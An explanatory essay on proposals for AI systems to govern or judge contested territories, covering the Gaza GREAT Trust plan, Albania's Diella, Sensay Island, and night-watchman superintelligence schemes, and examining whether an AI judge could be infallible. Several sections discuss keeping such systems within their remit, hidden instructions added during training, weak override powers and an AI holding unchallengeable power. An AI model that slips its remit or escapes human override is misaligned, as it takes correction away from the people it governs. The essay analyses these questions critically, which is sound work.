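# Government of Contested Regions by AI: The Case for Infallible AI Judges and the Risks

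## The idea and the argument for it

A contested region is a territory that two or more states or communities claim to own or govern. Some people propose that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should run such a place, or at least the parts of its public life that the claimants dispute. The system would apply the laws, manage trade and settle boundaries, and the residents would continue to govern themselves in everything else. Vasile, a Romanian researcher, has suggested AI as "a neutral management layer" to get around political divides between nations. In the boldest version, the system is also infallible, meaning that it cannot give a wrong ruling. This is a stronger claim than saying its rulings are final, which only means that nobody may appeal them. So far as the public record shows, nobody has put a contested region under such a system.

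### Why the ordinary remedies stall

Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence can go to a court that has authority over both. Rival claimants to a territory usually have no such court. Each has its own judges and expects the other's judges to favour the other side. A treaty does not provide a shared court. Hope and Ludlow (2025) point out in *Farewell to Westphalia*, a book on governing through blockchain technology, that most contracts are made within an established legal system, while treaties between states are not under any higher one. Each party has reasons to doubt that the other will keep its word, and a party that wins before an international court may still have no way to collect what it is awarded.

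*Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) distinguishes negotiation, in which the claimants talk to each other directly, from mediation, in which a neutral third party helps them talk. Both sides remain free to walk out of either. An outsider who decides the dispute has a harder task, because any decision about who owns the land favours somebody. According to *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023), recognising one claimant's sovereignty risks the hostility of the other. Companies face this problem as well as diplomats, since they also take positions on who holds a territory, and the drawing of borders in such conflicts has caused offence and complaints.

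International organisations may not solve this problem. Bell (2025) observes in *The Special International Peace Zone*, a study of interim administrations in places such as Danzig, Trieste and Kosovo, that states at war with each other rarely agree on how much legal or moral authority a permanent body of states has. The League of Nations consisted of member states, as the United Nations does now, and each claimant can identify friends and enemies among them.

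### North and South

In an invented case, two communities, North and South, both claim the district between them. Each has its own council and schools, and neither wants the other's. The district contains a port, a river, a hilltop shrine that both communities revere, and a customs house that brings in more public money than anything else nearby. North says the district lawfully belonged to it before the last war and that the war did not change this. South says its people built the port and have farmed along the river for generations. Each side's courts have ruled in its favor.

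Under the scheme, an AI system would collect customs, allot the river water, run the port and rule on disputes about these matters and the boundary. Both communities would keep self-government, meaning they could make their own laws and choose their own officials within whatever limits a higher authority sets. North would still run its own schools, for example. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines a similar arrangement for a superintelligent system but does not propose that anyone build one. In that definition, a constitution confines the system to a stated domain, and lower levels of government keep full authority over whatever they have not expressly delegated. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role, and they must renew it at intervals.

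### Four functions, which can come apart

"Governing the district" covers at least four functions. In the case of the river, somebody has to make the law, which might let each side draw half the summer flow, and less in a drought. Somebody has to administer it, opening the sluices each morning and keeping a log. If South complains in August that North took too much, and North replies that the drought had not yet begun, somebody has to judge which of them is right. If the ruling goes against North, somebody has to enforce it, perhaps by closing North's sluice or taking a fine out of its customs money.

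An AI system could perform any one of these and leave the other three to people. Governments already use AI in this piecemeal way, as *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes. In the American Medicare programme, private insurers use algorithms to approve or deny coverage. The algorithms administer a policy that people set, and Schneier and Sanders note that the same technology could serve the opposite policy, of approving necessary treatment as fast as possible. In 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to use AI publicly to help make a ruling. In Brazil, an AI system wrote the full text of a bill, which became law that same year when legislators passed it.

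The second choice for each function is whether the AI's output is advisory, meaning the people who receive it may ignore it, or binding, meaning they must follow it. This choice makes the AI a very different institution, because the two councils could reject a boundary it only recommended but would have to accept one it had the power to draw.

In the North and South scheme, the two councils make the law together by treaty, and the AI administers it and gives binding judgments. Either the councils or the AI could enforce it. The division between making law and judging is most likely to blur when the AI draws the boundary. The AI is judging if the treaty requires it to follow the old land register, but it is in effect making law if the treaty requires only a fair line, because it then has to decide what fairness requires.

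### How a model produces a ruling

An AI judge today would probably be a large language model, a system that learns patterns and relationships in language from massive amounts of text and can then write text of its own, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) explains. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further to fit a model specification, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as a document setting out how they intend the system to behave. To get a ruling, somebody gives the trained model a text containing the rules, the facts, the arguments and an instruction. In the experiments of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the text gave the arguments for one party, then those for the other,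 and asked the model to name on a separate line the party that should prevail. Pawar, Apte and Girish K. (2025), in *DRAssist*, asked for more detail in disputes over car insurance and internet domain names: which side was stronger overall, which of each side's demands to accept, and whether each argument was strong or weak. The ruling is the text that comes out. A model will write out reasons as well, but Eric Posner, a law professor who has tested AI models as judges, warned in an April 2026 lecture that those reasons may not be what produced the decision; the lecture is the subject of University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

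### The argument in six premises

Supporters of AI rule rarely lay out their whole case in one place. Put together in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Both sides prefer settled rule to continued conflict.
2. No human body has the trust of both.
3. An AI can be impartial between them.
4. An AI can rule without error.
5. An impartial and unerring judge has the right to bind them.
6. Both sides would obey its rulings, and it would stay within its remit.

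Therefore the two sides should give an AI judge binding power over what they dispute.

**Premise 1: settled rule beats conflict.** Much of the support for this is arithmetic. Suppose the district is worth 100 in all, each side thinks it has an even chance of taking the whole of it by force, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Each then expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 30 is better for both than war, so the judge has a wide range of divisions to choose from. But if each side thinks it has a four-in-five chance of winning, each expects 80 − 20 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both sides 60. The premise therefore requires the two sides to hold roughly compatible views of how a war would go. It also requires each side to prefer settled rule even after losing in court, as North would if a ruling gave South the port. The people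 who can restart the fighting must share this preference, and some of them may benefit from fighting.

**Premise 2 is that no human body can win both sides' trust.** Every human judge has a nationality, perhaps a religion, and a career that other people can help or harm, so a suspicious party can always find some connection to the enemy. Even a perfectly fair panel of foreign judges fails if South believes that North's allies picked it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an AI arbiter could help in disputes where the parties struggle to find a person who is impartial enough and whom both accept.

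The premise holds only if it is true of every human-run body the two sides could set up, not only those they have tried. That includes the kind Bell recommends, a panel of judges chosen by the contesting powers, on a model dating to the Jay Treaty of 1794.

**Premise 3: an AI can be impartial.** Impartiality here can mean that if the words "North" and "South" are swapped throughout a written dispute, they also swap in the ruling and nothing else changes. Supporters think an AI has an advantage because it has no relatives in the district and no use for a bribe. One member of the public surveyed for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) praised the "incorruptibility" of AI in legal decisions. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) adds experimental support. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges, and varied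 how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, although sympathy had somewhat influenced the human judges.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, goes further in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects that if rival parties, countries and religions each trained an AI for predictive accuracy, and each used the same techniques to find out what it really represents as true, the systems "will all give the same answer". North would not have to trust South's machine, because its own would reach the same conclusion. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a similar possibility, "verifiably neutral" AI adjudicators. Each side, or experts it trusts, must be able to check that the system is neutral. The training text must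 not favour one community, and neither must the evidence, since a model works only from the information it has. Shulman's prediction is about accuracy on matters of fact, but the premise also requires the systems to give the same answer on what counts as a fair share of a river.

**Premise 4: an AI can rule without error.** Supporters can cite another of Posner's experiments, about which country's or state's law should govern a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. Supporters would add that a machine can read every deed and tide table in the district and never gets tired, and that later models will be better still. But the premise is that an AI could not make an error, which is a stronger claim than that it has made none so far. For it to be true, every dispute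 between North and South must have a right answer, the rules and the available facts must be enough to determine it, and the system must reach it every time, including in cases that nobody foresaw.

Impartiality is different from freedom from error, though the two are easy to confuse. A coin toss is impartial between North and South, but in a dispute with two possible answers it is wrong half the time. The parties can test for partiality by swapping the names, even if they don't know the right answer, but to catch an error they need to know the right answer or have some way of finding it.

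**Premise 5 is that such a judge has the right to make binding decisions.** This premise moves from skill to legitimate authority, which is a right to rule and not just the power or ability to do so. The best-known philosophical support comes from Joseph Raz's "service conception", which Rost discusses. On this view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. North already has reason to take no more than its fair share of water. If it relies on its own judgment, it will sometimes take too much, and if it follows an unerring judge, it never will. On this argument, North has no grounds for complaint. A simpler defence holds that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, and Rost considers this the strongest case for AI government. Both defences assume that legitimacy depends on results and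 that neither community has a separate claim to a say in the decision. Raz's version also requires that the people of North and South can judge the system's track record for themselves.

**Premise 6: obedience, and staying within the remit.** Supporters have two reasons to expect obedience. A side that trusts the judge has less cause to defy it, and a treaty can set financial penalties for defiance in advance. Hope and Ludlow imagine states depositing resources in a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Monitoring bots would watch for violations, the treaty could "abide by the judgement of the bot", and the contract would deduct the fine without anyone's approval. They think smart contracts could play a part even in disputes over territorial control. North and South could each deposit a year's customs revenue, for example. The deposit would have to be worth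 more to each side than anything it could gain by defiance, and it could not physically remove a garrison that refused to leave the hill.

Developers could write the limits of the system's remit into its specification, so that it would refuse to rule on North's schools even if South asked it to. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly proposes AI agents that would carry out their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. This half of the premise holds only if the training works, and *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that the techniques for making models comply with a specification sometimes fail. It also requires that neither council, nor the company that built the system, can quietly rewrite the limits the two councils wrote.

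## Schemes that have been proposed

Several proposed schemes resemble the North and South arrangement in some respects. Four questions help to classify them. Would the AI make the law, administer it, judge disputes or enforce the result? Would its output bind people? Who could override the AI, meaning suspend, reverse or shut down its decisions? And who agreed to the arrangement?

Generally, the more power a scheme would give to an AI, the further it is from governing anybody. Albania already has an AI "minister", but as of August 2026 it had not begun its work on government contracts. The only proposed system that nobody could challenge would govern star systems that humans have not reached.

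### AI as an administrator: Gaza and Albania

Gaza is a contested region. Palestinians claim it as part of a Palestinian state, while Israel says it must be able to act there against Hamas, the Palestinian group that took over the territory. *The GREAT Trust* (2025) is a 38-page prospectus for rebuilding Gaza under American leadership. GREAT stands for Gaza Reconstitution, Economic Acceleration and Transformation. The White House was circulating the prospectus, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Circulating Plan to Transform Depopulated Gaza Into High-Tech Cash Cow*.

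The plan would build six to eight "AI-powered" cities on cleared ground. All services and economic activity there would go through AI-based digital systems that check each resident's identity. The prospectus gives almost no other detail about what AI would do in government, so the systems might only help residents renew permits, or they might decide who gets them.

People, not an AI, would govern Gaza under this plan. Israel would transfer its administrative authority to the Trust under an agreement with the United States, and the Trust would govern until a "reformed and deradicalized Palestinian Polity" was ready to take over. Israel would keep overarching rights to meet its security needs, and private contractors would police the territory alongside a growing local force. Even after the handover, the Trust might keep some powers under a compact with the new Palestinian government.

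The plan is more specific about technology for land. About 30% of Gaza's land is public, and the Trust would lease it for 25 to 99 years. Private owners could also hand over their land in exchange for a digital token, redeemable later for a rebuilt home. Investors might buy tokens too, as part owners. A blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, would register the holdings, and software might handle routine tasks such as paying dividends. The tokens would record transfers that people had already made. None of this requires a machine to judge who owned the land in the first place, which is the decision North and South need somebody to make.

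The United States and Israel would make the founding agreement. Individual Gazans could choose whether to put their land into the Trust, and whether to stay or accept $5,000 each, with subsidised food and rent, to move abroad. The plan assumes that a quarter would leave and that three-quarters of those would not come back. It would require the agreement of Palestinians as a community only at the end, when they and Israel would settle long-term security arrangements before the Trust gave up power.

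The prospectus defends the plan by arguing that Gaza's economy collapsed under Hamas and that the Trust would bring jobs, permanent housing and eventually Palestinian self-government. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, objects that the projects depend on taking Palestinian land and exploiting Gaza's natural resources for the benefit of foreign corporations and American partners in the region. King's College London's *What the leaked Gaza plan tells us about US regional strategy* calls direct trusteeship perhaps the most radical element. The dispute is about which people would govern Gaza and hardly concerns the AI systems.

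The government of Albania, which is not a contested region, has defended an AI administrator with an argument much like premise 2, that people are too closely tied to one another to be trusted. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported his promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". In a later interview, quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals. He added that Albania is a country of cousins, where entirely fair dealings are difficult.

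Eleven months after the appointment, Diella's work on tenders had still not begun. Rama said it would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The government had promised that outsiders could audit Diella's decisions, but it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, so it is unclear whether Diella's assessments would bind officials or only advise them. At the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, Rama was still promoting Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

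By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) notes that the agency used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The director and deputy director face charges, though nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders.

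The allegations may turn out to be false, but they point to a gap in Rama's argument that would remain even if every official were cleared. Diella has no cousins to favor, but the people who write its instructions and decide which files it receives might favor theirs. A suspicious party in North or South would ask about those people first.

Diella is at least easy to stop. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government, saying she had agreed to appear as a virtual assistant on a public website, not as a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but let the case go ahead, Ta Nea reported. As for consent, Albanians elected the government that made the appointment. Opposition members of parliament protested so loudly when Rama presented it that the speaker suspended the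 debate after 25 minutes.

### A council of chatbots

Sensay Island would give AI far more power over far fewer people. Dan Thomson, founder of the AI company Sensay, claims to have acquired an island in the Philippine province of Palawan in 2025. He declared it a micronation, a self-declared country that other states do not recognise. In *He declared a new country governed by AI*, a report for CNN Travel, McBride put its population at one, a groundskeeper called Mike. Thomson said about 12,000 people had registered interest in becoming residents. He also said he held a lease and development rights, but did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents.

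In one scheme, AI systems modelled on historical figures make up the government. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) lists Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister, and Eleanor Roosevelt as the head of foreign affairs. A resident, or an "e-resident" living elsewhere, can submit a proposal. Each AI system then sets out its points and reviews those of the others, and the council votes. People have to carry out the council's decisions.

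Thomson told McBride that this last step is a weak spot, because it is hard to find an impartial person who will "actually follow every decision to the letter". He expects this to be less of a problem once the AI systems have their own bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets and can hire contractors themselves. The council would then administer the island as well as make its laws.

Thomson favors the scheme because it would remove lobbyists and personal gain from government. He wants decisions to be "purely objective, based on their historical characters", but those two aims conflict. The real Churchill despised Gandhi, and the council would include AI versions of both. Thomson answers that the models will reproduce how the figures made large decisions and leave out their grievances. Someone would still have to decide which of Churchill's opinions were sound judgment and which were grievances,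 and that person would shape the council's rulings without voting on them.

Residents can nominate a replacement for any member of the cabinet and then vote on it. Thomson would set no limit on their choice, even if they chose Stalin and Genghis Khan. Alondra Nelson, of the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that the scheme's founding principles are "deeply anti-democratic", whatever voting comes later, because a single company and a single founder set it up.

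The island has one advantage over a contested region: its future residents would all have applied to join. The people of North and South already live in the district, and many would refuse the scheme if asked. An AI government might also get involved in territorial disputes. Thomson worries most that somebody will nominate a Caesar-like character who tries to capture more land.

### A peacekeeper for existing states

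*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) applies the idea to real states and their quarrels. It proposes that one or more leading powers build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system more capable than any human, and give it the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a concept that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people against violence and theft and does almost nothing else. The proposal assumes that developers have largely worked out how to make an AI system pursue the goals they intend.

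This night watchman would leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent countries from building a rival ASI that could overpower it. To win the major powers' support, Neyman proposes that they first agree on a written specification of the watchman's duties. They would then need enough access to the training process to check that nobody had added a secret instruction.

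The specification would not cover every dispute. For the rest, a panel could interpret the text, as courts interpret statutes, or the ASI could predict what a given panel would agree on. Neyman also tentatively suggests that the ASI could work out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". That might get powerful states to sign, but it would be an odd rule for an impartial judge. If South's army were twice the size of North's, South would get a better bargain for that reason alone.

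Taiwan is the hard case. Beijing says the island is part of China, while the government in Taipei says the People's Republic has never ruled it and has no right to. Neyman would like the night watchman to prevent a Chinese invasion but thinks an explicit exception for Taiwan may be necessary to get China to agree. With that exception, the night watchman would keep the peace in most of the world but not in one of the places where ownership is most disputed.

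One reader replied to the essay by asking what would happen if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be ordinary policing if Taiwan is part of China, but a small invasion if it is not. The night watchman would have to take a position on who owns Taiwan to tell which it was, so even a system meant only to prevent aggression would end up judging a territorial claim. Another reader doubted that the machine would add much, since powerful states have seldom deferred to impartial judges even when they could have found suitable people.

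As a fallback, Neyman suggests that the United States and China each build their own system if they cannot trust a single one. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system would oversee everyone else. The Taiwan problem would then return, because the two systems could disagree about whether to stop an invasion, and the essay does not say who would decide. Shulman's prediction that rival systems will all give the same answer would help only if it applied to questions of sovereignty.

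The major powers could, by consensus, change the night watchman's duties or shut it down. Smaller states would not have this power, even though the system would protect and monitor them. Taiwan's government, for example, might have no vote on the exception that mattered most to it.

### A nightwatchman in every star system

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 August 2026, is the proposal closest to an infallible authority over self-governing populations. It concerns the settlement of space, and would place an unchallengeable AI system in every inhabited star system to enforce a short universal code, leaving the inhabitants to run everything else.

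The idea appears briefly in a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a nightwatchman ASI, so that the colonists could not send out their own probes to seize what belongs to others. Neyman learned after writing his essay that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had already been thinking about something very similar in 2022.

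Distance is the reason for putting an enforcer in each place. A government on Earth can usually punish an offender after the offence. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and they might then prefer to strengthen their own defences instead of punishing the aggressor. Forethought supposes that settlements could usually defend themselves fairly well, but a single rogue star system could still do enormous harm. Its people might join a race for resources that burned up much of the resources at stake. They might set off a physical catastrophe such as false vacuum decay, which, if physics permits it, would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. They might also create suffering on an astronomical scale while nobody outside could intervene.

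The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Departures may have to wait until people have reflected properly on its design and rules.
2. In the new settlement, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody there could defeat it. It monitors industry and new AI systems for anything that might become a challenger.
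3. It stops anyone from breaking the universal code, and it lets no probe leave without a copy of itself on board.
4. If residents ask, it enforces contracts between them and people in other star systems. It might also collect taxes for public goods.
5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote of everyone.

The code has three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe and do not create astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman would judge cases under this code and enforce its decisions, which would be completely binding, but it would make no laws of its own.

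The fourth step resembles what North and South want from a treaty. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote resources to something Andy values, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep devoting those resources for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman at each end would let both rely on the bargain from the first day.

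Forethought wants the code enforced with "100% reliability". A note to the essay relaxes this slightly, requiring only that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, be far below one. Suppose there are a billion galaxies with a million inhabited star systems each, and one nightwatchman per system, making 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. If each has a probability *p* of ever failing, the expected number of failures is 10¹⁵ × *p*. To bring that down to one in a hundred, *p* has to be 10⁻¹⁷. Forethought concedes that perfect reliability is out of reach today, and puts its hope in backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

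A proof of that kind would show that the nightwatchman follows its rules, but not that the rules assign property to the right people. Somebody has to decide who owns a galaxy before a nightwatchman can protect property rights in it, and the *AI 2040* supplement has drawn criticism on this point. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a future in which people who were rich when advanced AI arrived buy up other people's claims to space and keep them for good. It suggests banning the sale of such claims. It also suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years now and letting later generations decide about each further shell of space. A perfectly reliable nightwatchman could enforce either rule, or the arrangement the paper objects to. North and South still disagree about who owns the port, and somebody must decide that before a guard can protect the owner.

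Forethought acknowledges drawbacks. One is lock-in, where a rule or institution can no longer be changed. A code that covered too much and was hard to revise could shut off moral and social progress, while one that covered too little or was too easy to revise would let rogue actors find a way around it. Forethought argues that the alternatives may be worse, such as having one wise AI make every important decision in each star system, and that the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that would still prevent catastrophe.

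Another drawback is that identical nightwatchmen would share any bug. Using different designs would reduce that danger, but each additional design is another chance for a flaw. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every star system has a faulty nightwatchman. With ten, the chance that all are faulty is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to nearly 10%. Ten designs are safer if the harm from a failure stays within one star system, but one design is safer if a single failure could destroy everything.

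The essay also accepts that some people would value life under a nightwatchman less because they care about freedom, self-determination or privacy. Surveillance would have to be fairly extensive and might cover every large industrial facility. Forethought suggests limiting it by having the nightwatchmen monitor closely for universe-destroying weapons and much less closely for unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen might also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nothing would then prevent a cruel society from creating suffering.

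Forethought would "probably oppose" a nightwatchman if it were impossible to get strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code. The essay argues that people should not trust any present government with such power, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought expects provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits to be possible eventually. The claim that the system would stay within its remit is the second half of premise 6, and the people who have gone furthest in imagining an unchallengeable AI think the whole idea depends on it.

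The override on a nightwatchman is weak by design. The inhabitants of a star system could not suspend or dissolve the role, as human institutions can in Rost's model of a bounded superintelligent authority. The inhabitants could at most take part in a wider vote to change the nightwatchman's rules, and Forethought leaves open who would have a vote. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements would lose even that option, because messages from the centre could no longer reach them. The first settlers might accept these terms when they boarded the probe, but their descendants would be born under them without having agreed.

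### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Function given to the AI | Does its output bind? | Who could override it | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Trust plan for Gaza (proposed) | Administering services in new cities, in ways the plan leaves vague | Unspecified | The Trust, as the governing body | The United States and Israel; individual Gazans choose whether to give up land or leave |
| Diella, Albania (appointed; tender work still planned in August 2026) | Helping to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders | Unclear | The government and the courts | An elected government, against opposition protests |
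| Sensay Island (claimed; one inhabitant) | Making decisions for the island, and later administering them | Yes, if people carry the decisions out | Residents, who can vote to replace council members | Residents, by applying |
| Neyman's night watchman (imagined) | Judging and stopping aggression between states | Yes, by force if necessary | A consensus of the major powers | The major powers, by treaty |
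| Forethought's nightwatchman (imagined) | Judging and enforcing a short universal code | Yes, with no possibility of resistance | Legitimate authorities, while messages can still reach it | Unsettled; later generations are born under it |

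## What it would mean for a judge to be infallible

Forethought's demand for "100% reliability" concerns enforcement: a nightwatchman must never fail to carry out its code. Premise 4 of the case for AI rule demands something else, a judge that never gives a wrong ruling. The word "infallible" blurs this demand, because people use it for at least four different claims:

1. The judge is always right. Every ruling matches what the rules and the facts require.
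2. Nobody can appeal its rulings.
3. Its rulings create the right answer. If it rules that the boundary follows the ridge, then the boundary follows the ridge, and before the ruling there was nothing to be right or wrong about.
4. Everyone must act as if it were right. South pays the fine even if its whole council thinks the judge misread the tide tables.

North and South could sign a treaty that rules out appeals, defines the boundary as wherever the judge draws it, and obliges everyone to comply. But no treaty can make the judge right, because that depends on how good the judge is and on whether the disputes have right answers at all.

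The duty to act as if the judge were right can be mild or severe. Ordinary courts require the loser to comply but let it complain that the ruling was a mistake. A harsher regime would forbid South's newspapers to print the complaint, which would remove one of the few ways anyone might discover an error.

### The scorer

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses a game to explain the difference between a final ruling and a correct one. At first the game has no official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree, even though each wants to win. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, and a player who announces a different score has no effect on the result. The scorer can still misapply the rule, so the score is not simply whatever the scorer says it is, although some legal theorists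 have made that claim about the law and supreme courts.

Hart thinks this confuses two games. In the ordinary game, the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer's job is to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but the ruling is wrong, because the rule has a core of settled meaning that anyone can check the ruling against. In the other game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. This scorer never makes a mistake, because there is no separate scoring rule for a ruling to break.

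Whether an AI judge can err about the boundary between North and South depends on the wording of their treaty. If the treaty requires the judge to follow the old land register and makes its rulings final, the judge can still err, and anyone with a copy of the register can point out the error. If the treaty defines the boundary as whatever line the judge announces, the judge cannot err, and a device that picked the line at random would be equally infallible under the same treaty.

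Hart adds that a game can survive some wrong rulings, but if they become frequent, either the players stop accepting them or the game turns into scorer's discretion. An appeal court doesn't remove the risk, because the judge who hears the final appeal may also be mistaken.

Justice Robert Jackson of the United States Supreme Court acknowledged that his own court was fallible in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts should reopen criminal convictions that state courts had upheld. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some share of the decisions. These reversals reflect a difference in outlook between the judges and do not prove that the reviewing court did better justice. If there were a "super-Supreme Court", it would reverse many of his court's reversals. He concluded that his court's finality did not come from infallibility: "we are infallible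 only because we are final."

An AI judge sitting above the courts of North and South would reverse some of their rulings. Its supporters could not count those reversals as corrections unless they had a separate reason to think the AI was right.

### Missing facts and unfinished rules

Suppose the councils want a judge whose rulings are not only final but also right every time, by standards that exist before it rules. Premise 4 already requires sufficient facts, complete rules and a right answer in every case. For other people to know that the judge is right, they also need some way to check. It takes experiments to find out how often today's AI judges err, but these conditions would limit even a perfect reasoner.

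South's claim that its people built the port may be true, but the builders are dead and the payroll burned in the war. A good enough forgery of the payroll would mislead even a judge that reasons flawlessly. Courts deal with missing facts through burdens of proof, under which a party loses if it cannot support its claim. An AI judge could apply such a rule perfectly, and its rulings would be right in the limited sense that they followed from the evidence and the burden of proof. Some would still be wrong about facts such as who built the port, and a community that lost its port for lack of records would probably not consider the judge infallible.

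The rules may also fail to settle a case. The river treaty might let each side draw 50 units of water a day, half the usual summer flow, and contain no clause about drought. If the flow fell to 60 in a dry August, both sides would still have a right to 50. The judge could cut them equally, to 30 each. It could protect the older use, giving South's farms their full 50 and North 10. Or it could put drinking water first, giving North's town the 20 it needs and South the other 40. None of these rulings would give both sides their 50, and the treaty provides no basis for choosing among them.

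Hart calls the uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture", and his example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argues that nobody can write rules that settle every case in advance, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not made up their minds about the cases they failed to foresee. The people who wanted a quiet park never decided how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars, so they have to decide when such a case comes up.

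A powerful AI might help the councils a great deal with foresight. Before they signed, it could simulate ten thousand summers and list situations for them to legislate for. But intelligence alone cannot supply the missing decision, because the decision is about what North and South want. The AI could try to predict what they would have agreed if they had discussed drought, much as Neyman's night watchman might predict a panel's verdict. There may be no such agreement to predict, though, because the councils may have left drought out of the treaty after trying and failing to agree about it.

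The lawmakers could instead write a rigid rule, such as that the upstream side always draws first. The judge would then have an answer for every drought. But, as Hart says of rigid rules in general, the lawmakers would be settling future cases blindly. In a drought, the rule might let North fill its fountains while South's orchards dried out.

Vague rules have the opposite weakness. If the treaty required the port to charge a "fair rate", some charges would be obviously extortionate and others too low to keep the port open. Hart uses the same phrase as an example and thinks there is no uniquely correct answer between such extremes, only reasonable compromises among conflicting interests.

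### Whether hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that right answers were much more common than this. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) imagines a legislature that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. Few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts, and the public is divided. Dworkin argues that there is still a right answer about whether the contract is valid, though many people would say there isn't. Lawyers, he says, treat a contract as either valid or not, and a judge has a duty to enforce it if it is valid and a duty not to if it isn't. Disagreement doesn't show that a question has no right answer, since people also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes, and he either did or did not.

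But there is presumably a physical fact about what happened to the princes, while it is harder to say what could make one answer about the contract right. Dworkin compares law to a literary game. The players discuss things Dickens left out of *David Copperfield*, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. They accept a claim if it makes better sense of what Dickens wrote than its denial does. Similarly, Dworkin holds that a claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it over the opposite claim. He judges a justification by how much of the settled law it fits and how good it is as political morality.

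For the river, this would mean studying the rest of the treaty. If North and South split the customs money equally and have the same number of berths in the port, the principle that best justifies the treaty may be equality, which favours 30 units each. If many clauses protect people who were already using something, the older farms have the better case.

Hart replied that this method only postpones the judge's choice. He agreed that judges look for principles behind the existing law and reason from them by analogy. But one clause of the treaty may require equal shares while another protects existing users, and these two principles can support different rulings. Unless the law also ranks the principles, the judge has to choose between them, as a conscientious legislator would, and so makes a little new law. If Hart is right, an AI judge could rule wisely or foolishly on the drought, but not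 infallibly, because the law contains no answer for it to find.

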